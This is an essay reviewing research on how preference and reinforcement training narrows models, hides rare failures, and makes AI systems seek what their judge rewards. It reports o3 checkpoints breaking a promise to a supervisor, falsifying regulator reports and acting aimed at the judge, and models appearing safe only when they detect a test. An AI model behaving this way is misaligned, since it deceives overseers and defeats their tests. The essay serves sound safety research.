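Rare failures are hard to find by sampling from a model that has narrowed over many rounds of preference training, but a tester can still compute how likely they are from the model's token probabilities. An answer with a probability of one in a million appears about once in a million samples, while computing its probability takes a single pass through the model. If narrowing lowers a failure's probability on every query, as for the first model in the table, Jones and colleagues' method can still measure that probability on a handful of queries.

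This advantage disappears when elicitation probabilities are estimated from sampled answers. With 500 answers per query, the estimate for a one-in-a-million failure is almost always zero. Zero has no logarithm, so it gives no usable score, and the method needs ten usable scores to fit its line.

Using a fixed sentence avoids that problem but can make the forecast too low. The training loop may teach a model to avoid the test sentence while leaving it as likely as before to give the same advice in other words.

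The model's earlier versions could help developers who train in rounds. If a failure appeared in 1% of the first model's answers, 10,000 samples from that model contain about 100 examples. Developers can compute how likely the newest model is to write each example and reweight them, as Angell and colleagues did with their altered model. If the examples are on average a ten-thousandth as likely as before, they account for a failure rate of about one in a million in the newest model. None of these papers tested this method, and it would miss failures that the first model hardly ever produced. Long answers would also make the weights vary widely, so a few examples could dominate the estimate.

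Narrowing is harder to deal with when it removes a failure from common queries but leaves it on rare ones, as for the second model in the table. Even if test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, as Jones and colleagues assume, a test of 1,000 queries has only a 0.1% chance of including one of those rare queries, and the token probabilities on the other queries may give no sign of the failure. The assumption fails if users change their habits, or if the test queries come from an attacker model that has also narrowed.

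Williams and colleagues offer some evidence on how much changes in use matter. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had a newer model write the next response, and compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in those responses with the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, changes in users' conversations between releases threw the predicted rates off by a factor of at most about 2.5. Differences between the simulation and the real product mattered more. One behaviour, using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search, was 21 times as common as predicted.

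These results are reassuring about common failures and ordinary changes in use, but they don't cover rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that the simulations can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million conversations.

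Methods that estimate smaller probabilities also require someone to name the behaviour first. Jones and colleagues need a sentence, a keyword or an answer to a multiple-choice question, and Angell and colleagues need a judge that recognizes the harm. Auditors can't estimate the probability of a failure that nobody has thought of, so they have to notice it in sampled outputs. Williams and colleagues' audit of simulated conversations would have found the calculator behaviour, which was relatively common, before release. A new kind of failure just below their detection threshold of 1 in 35,000 could occur more than 28,000 times in a billion uses.

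## Failures the judge catches, rewards or never sees

The judge's scores during training largely determine how common a failure is when auditors later sample the model's outputs. Failures the judge penalizes become rare, and those it rewards become more common. A failure that never appears in the training samples gets no score, so training doesn't correct it directly.

### How a trait spreads without being rewarded

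Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe all three outcomes with one equation. Let $s$ be 1 if an output shows some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\omega$ be the output's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. The average of $\omega$ over the old model's outputs is 1, so the trait's share of outputs changes by

$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

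Biologists call this the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average level of a trait in a population. Suppose 1% of outputs show a trait. If an update halves the probability of those outputs, the covariance is −0.5 percentage points and the share falls to 0.5%. If the update raises their probability by half, the share rises to 1.5%. If no output shows the trait, $s$ is always 0, so the covariance is 0 and the share can't change.

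The equation is an identity, so it can't predict which traits a given reward will favour. But it shows that a trait can spread even if the judge doesn't reward it, as long as it is more common in outputs that score well for other reasons. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking.

They showed this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt mentioned that another person had suggested one of the four options, and the model earned a reward only for the right answer. The share of right suggestions ranged from 10% to 90% across training runs. After training, the researchers gave the model 512 questions with wrong suggestions and measured how far its answers followed them. Models trained on suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one.

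The answer key had no errors in these runs, so a developer who checked the judge's decisions one by one would have found them all correct. The model received no reward when it followed a wrong suggestion. But a suggestion that is right half the time is twice as likely to be correct as a random guess among four options, so following suggestions earned more reward on average than guessing.

### Teaching o3 checkpoints what their judge wants

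Working out what the judge will score highly is a more general habit that can earn rewards on many kinds of task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, call this habit reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), they measured it in o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions the developers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming task by hard-coding the answers its tests expect. If it avoids cheating only because the judge would probably notice, it is seeking reward without hacking, and its code looks the same as that of a model that never considered cheating.

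Because the two look alike whenever the judge rewards what the developers want, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about the judge. The method has three steps:

1. A language model writes thousands of articles, memos and transcripts from an invented world. In one set, the judge rewards some feature of code and another party prefers the opposite. In the second set, the preferences are reversed.
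2. One copy of the model trains on each set. The documents describe what the parties prefer but never show an AI model acting on it.
3. Both copies do the same coding tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses the feature.

If $R$ is the share of programs with feature $f$, the gap in the judge's favour is

$$R(\text{judge wants } f,\ \text{other party doesn't}) - R(\text{other party wants } f,\ \text{judge doesn't})$$

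A model that used the feature 70% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second would have a gap of 50 points. The opposing party is needed because a model told only about the judge might follow the judge's preference to help users, assuming they want the same thing.

The features were style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The other parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run that trained o3's capabilities without safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of parties, then tested the copies on 14 kinds of coding task.

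On average, the gap in the judge's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party opposed the judge. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents. The rise was clear on two of the four main tasks and uneven on the other two.

### Honesty that depends on the reward

A second experiment replaced style with honesty. In one set of documents, the judge rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other set the two were reversed. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a task that it could complete only with that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

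| Checkpoint | Judge rewards finishing the task | Judge rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap was also much larger for the late checkpoint in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator. The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so it already behaved as if the judge rewarded finishing the task. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the judge rewarded honesty.

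An overseer could therefore get opposite results from the same checkpoint. If the model believed the test rewarded honesty, it would seldom break its promise, and the failure would look rare. Its written reasoning sometimes reveals the motive, but not reliably. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the judge in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%.

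Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models with known habits. Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained two open models to cheat on programming tests. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on one style feature rose from 33 points before that training to 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had learned the habit less thoroughly. The method also usually identified which party a model had been trained to please, but it failed on three of four tasks for a model trained to please users.

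The main weakness is that all the evidence of growth during training comes from one run of one model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect by comparing Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but didn't find it. This is a reason to be careful about generalizing from o3, but it is weak evidence that Olmo has no such tendency, because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. They caution that a null result on a new model may only mean that the setup was poor.

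The o3 run also used reinforcement learning rather than DPO on preference pairs. Both methods favour answers a judge scores highly, so reward-seeking could grow in a preference loop too, but this experiment doesn't test that.

### Varied training and general strategies

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), led by Teun van der Weij with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, examines which training pressures make a trait more common. Its framework, trait selection decomposition, measures each pressure separately. It predicts that with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

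In an invented example, a model trains for 1,000 rounds, divided equally among several environments. Each environment has its own trick, whose odds rise by 2% whenever that environment comes up. Reward-seeking works everywhere, so its odds rise by 2% every round, but it starts a million times rarer than each trick. With two environments, each trick gets 500 rounds and ends up 50 times as common as reward-seeking. With ten environments, each trick gets 100 rounds, and reward-seeking ends up 55 times as common as each trick.

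*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical toy model. In that model, reward-seeking needs more varied training to dominate if it is rarer at the start. Both arguments assume that the model being trained can work out what the judge wants in most environments. They also apply to honest problem-solving, which works in many environments. Varied training should therefore weaken narrow tricks, but it doesn't determine whether the general strategy that replaces them is the one developers want.

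Training on a wider range of prompts, an obvious response to narrowing, shows the judge more failures, but it may also strengthen the habit of pleasing the judge. The o3 experiment can't show how large this effect is, because Højmark and colleagues varied the amount of training, not its variety.

### How a larger search multiplies a checker's mistakes

A failure can also earn rewards because the judge makes mistakes, and drawing more answers gives it more chances. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) analyze mathematics training in which a program checks the answers. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a sampled solution is sound and $\varepsilon$ the chance that an unsound one passes the check. Among the solutions that pass, the unsound share is

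$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 5\%$, if half the solutions to a problem pass, about 5% of the passes are false positives. That share rises to 37% if one solution in eight passes, and to 79% if one in 16 does. A developer who draws two answers per problem will rarely get a passing solution to the harder problems, so those problems seldom enter the training data. Drawing 16 answers adds them to the data, along with their false positives.

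Rao and colleagues tested the prediction by grouping problems according to how many samples it took to get both a pass and a failure. People and two language models then checked solutions that had passed. These are the shares they judged unsound:

| Samples needed | Human experts | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

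The share rises with the number of samples, whether human experts or language models do the checking. The models flagged far fewer errors than the experts, so a developer who relied on the models would underestimate the problem. If the experts were right, the better of the two models missed at least half the unsound solutions in the hardest group.

In another experiment, Rao and colleagues changed 20% of the answers in the answer key to 0. When they drew two solutions per problem, at least one matched the false answer in 4.3% of cases, compared with 28.1% when they drew 16. Chance explains most of the difference, though they compare the larger search to an adversary. If each solution has a 2.2% probability of giving the answer 0, at least one will match 4.3% of the time with two tries and 30% of the time with 16.

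Sampling fewer solutions per problem did not work well either. With the corrupted key, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 20.0% to 12.7% accuracy over four rounds when it sampled two solutions per problem. With 16, its accuracy rose from 19.5% to 20.8% and then fell to 19.1%. Sampling 16 produced many more false matches, but also about four times as many training pairs.

Rao and colleagues' own method draws two solutions and, if both are wrong, shows the model its failed attempt and the right answer and asks for a correction. It then removes the final answer and keeps the correction only if the model can reach the right answer from the remaining steps. The method matched the false answers in only 4.9% of cases, and accuracy rose to 20.4%. With a clean answer key, it reached 22.2%, compared with 20.7% for 16 draws, though on Qwen3-4B the two were almost level. The check tests whether the steps lead to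 the expected answer, so it can't detect a wrong expected answer when the model finds plausible steps leading to it.

Even with a perfect answer key, a large search would still have drawbacks. On a set of mathematics problems, training with 16 draws moved the model 2.3 times as far from its reference, measured by KL divergence, as the new method did. Learning an answer that the model almost never writes requires a larger change to its probabilities, which may also affect its answers to other prompts.

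### Situations that training never covers

No judge scores a failure that appears only on prompts outside the training set. The failure can still become more or less common, because an update that improves one answer changes weights that the model uses for others. In Soubki and colleagues' tests, for example, the tendency to follow suggestions carried over to new questions.

Developers can try to make traits carry over to new situations on purpose. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train models on truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and openness to correction, aiming for these traits to persist outside the training set. The training used realistic situations from fields such as health and education. One kind of scenario that OpenAI describes tests whether a model admits uncertainty instead of overstating a scientific conclusion. If such traits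 carry over widely, a failure can become rarer even if no judge has seen it.

How well this works depends on how closely behaviour in one situation is tied to behaviour in another. *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) analyzes this with an economic model in which a trainer dictates an agent's actions in some situations. The agent then adjusts its general bias, compromising between its old preferences and its new ones, and acts on that bias in all other situations.

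The best training in this model over-corrects. Suppose an agent usually accepts 10 units of risk, the trainer wants 6, and the agent's habit moves only halfway toward the level the trainer demands. If the trainer demands 6, the agent will still accept 8 in untrained situations. To get 6 there, the trainer has to demand 2, which makes the agent too cautious in the trained situations. A slightly too strict judge could therefore improve behavior somewhat on prompts it doesn't score.

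If the agent could have any pattern of biases, training in one situation gives no information about another, so the trainer can do no better than correct the situations that matter most. A sufficiently pessimistic trainer may prefer not to train at all. These results are about an idealized agent and were not measured in language models, but they show why success on trained prompts does not establish that behaviour improved on other prompts.

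*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that in controlled environments, models learned to appear safe only when a situation looked like a test. In some cases, ordinary performance scores stayed level or improved while such shortcuts became more common. Some shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove.

### When the judge learns only from current answers

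The judge can also lose coverage of old failures. Developers often retrain a reward model between rounds because its accuracy can drop quickly when the answers it scores change. For this reason, Meta collected new human comparisons of its latest Llama 2 chat answers before each round of tuning. But if the new comparisons replace the old ones, the judge is no longer trained on the failures that earlier rounds suppressed.

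A simple judge might score a suggested present by multiplying its charm by 2 and subtracting 3 if the present is poisonous. A rosebush with a charm of 0.5 scores 1.0, and foxglove tea with a charm of 0.9 scores −1.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the tea wins 10% of comparisons with the rosebush. After several rounds, the model being trained has stopped suggesting poisonous presents, and the developers train a new judge on current answers alone. None of these answers suggests a poisonous present, so a judge that starts without the 3-point penalty never learns it. The new judge gives the tea 1.8, and the tea wins 69% of comparisons with the rosebush.

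The judge's test scores would not show the loss, because a test on current answers would almost never include a poisonous one. The scores could even rise, because the judge can specialize in the differences that still occur.

Real reward models start from language models trained on text about foxglove, so they would probably keep some of the penalty. A judge trained further from its old weights may also keep it for a while, because data without poisonous answers provide no direct training signal to change it. Obscure or subtle failures are more worrying, especially if the judge learned about them only from earlier comparisons. None of the experiments in the preceding sections measured how quickly a reward model loses such knowledge when retrained on narrowed data, so the size of the effect is an open question.

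People who label comparisons can limit the damage. If the retrained judge favours the tea by 0.8 points, the tea's odds grow by a factor of about 2.2 in each idealized round. Starting from one in a million, it would appear about once in 20,000 answers after five rounds. People comparing 10,000 pairs would then begin to see it again, and it would need about 12 rounds to reach 1% of outputs. Human labels can therefore restore the penalty before the failure becomes common, if people recognize it and their few comparisons have enough weight. A self-judged loop like the one Yuan and colleagues built has no outside labels to do this.

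Suppressed behaviour can return after further training, as variety did in Olmo 3's Instruct model and opposing values did in Dierking and colleagues' experiments. Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of one checkpoint on documents that contained no examples of broken promises, and promise-breaking moved to opposite extremes in the two copies. Evidently the checkpoint could still be trained towards either behaviour, although the researchers didn't reverse the beliefs of a copy they had already trained.

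### The case for a narrower model

Many developers would accept these risks because a narrower model has advantages. Users meet penalized failures less often, and overseers have less to examine. In the example of the four presents, an overseer who has judged only the rosebush has judged one of the four behaviours both before and after training, but that behaviour's share of outputs rises from 25% to 99.3% after five rounds with a replaced reference model. Narrowing therefore improves coverage if coverage means the share of actual use that someone has judged.

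Narrow behaviour also makes anomalies easier to detect. When a model nearly always answers a request in the same way, an automatic monitor can flag any other answer without raising many false alarms. Companies that use a model for one well-defined job may benefit more from consistency than from variety.

The argument is strongest when the judge is accurate on the behaviour that remains and people use the model in roughly the ways its developers tested. A mistake about the most common answer affects more users as that answer takes over. If an answer given 99.3% of the time turns out to be harmful, almost every user receives it, compared with a quarter of users of the original model.

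The o3 results also show that consistent behaviour under one set of conditions can be a poor guide to behaviour under another. In two independent attempts at the promise task, the late checkpoint would have made the same choice 84% of the time when it believed that the judge rewarded honesty, and 77% of the time when it believed that the judge rewarded finishing the task. The early checkpoint's figures were 64% and 52%. The late checkpoint was therefore easier to predict than the early one for someone who knew what it believed about its judge, but harder for someone who didn't.

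Narrowing is a reasonable goal when developers can specify the right behaviour and monitor departures from it. It is less suitable for a general assistant, because users will bring it situations nobody tested.

### Keeping more failures in view

Developers can measure sets of outputs as well as individual answers. Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking traits that the reward doesn't target throughout training. This takes fairly little computation with the Price equation, which requires only a set of scored samples and their probabilities before and after an update. Developers can use it to detect rising sycophancy even while every individual answer still looks acceptable. But they have to choose the trait in advance, and the estimate is zero for any behaviour missing from the samples, even if the model could still produce it.

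To check whether a judge still recognises failures that have disappeared from current samples, developers can save comparisons in which earlier judges or people rejected those failures, and test every new judge on them. If its accuracy on this set falls while its accuracy on current answers holds, the judge is forgetting. Mixing some of the saved comparisons into the judge's training data should prevent this. Doing so is safer than putting old answers back into the model's own training data, where a failure that the judge overrates could return as a preferred answer.

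Højmark and colleagues could see reward-seeking grow only because OpenAI had saved several checkpoints from the same training run. A late checkpoint alone would have shown a large gap but not whether training had produced it. In their shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they argue that developers should look for reward-seeking during training, not only after release.

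Prompts from outside the training loop can expose failures that the training prompts never trigger. Users, domain experts and unrelated datasets are better sources than the model itself or an attacker model whose prompts have also become less varied. Developers should reserve some of these prompts for testing and never reward the model on them. Otherwise the model may learn what the judge rewards on those prompts too, and they will no longer be an independent check. A model can still recognize an unseen prompt as a test. Højmark and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the judge and the user as a test, and then submitted the code the user wanted.

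Separately trained judges reduce false positives if they make different mistakes. In the earlier example, where one solution in 16 passes, 79% of the passing solutions are unsound. A second judge that also passes 5% of unsound solutions, independently of the first, would cut that share to 16%. If it made many of the same mistakes and caught only half of the unsound solutions the first judge passed, the share would fall only to 65%. The language models in Rao and colleagues' study missed many errors that people found, so developers shouldn't assume that two automatic judges make independent mistakes.

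A judge may pass on traits as well as mistakes to the model it scores. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how traits travel through a judge's scores. A second judge built from the same base model could share those traits, which is a reason to use a different model family or human judges. Keeping one judge out of training and using it only for audits is also worthwhile. Because the model isn't trained directly on that judge's scores, disagreement between it and the training judge remains informative.
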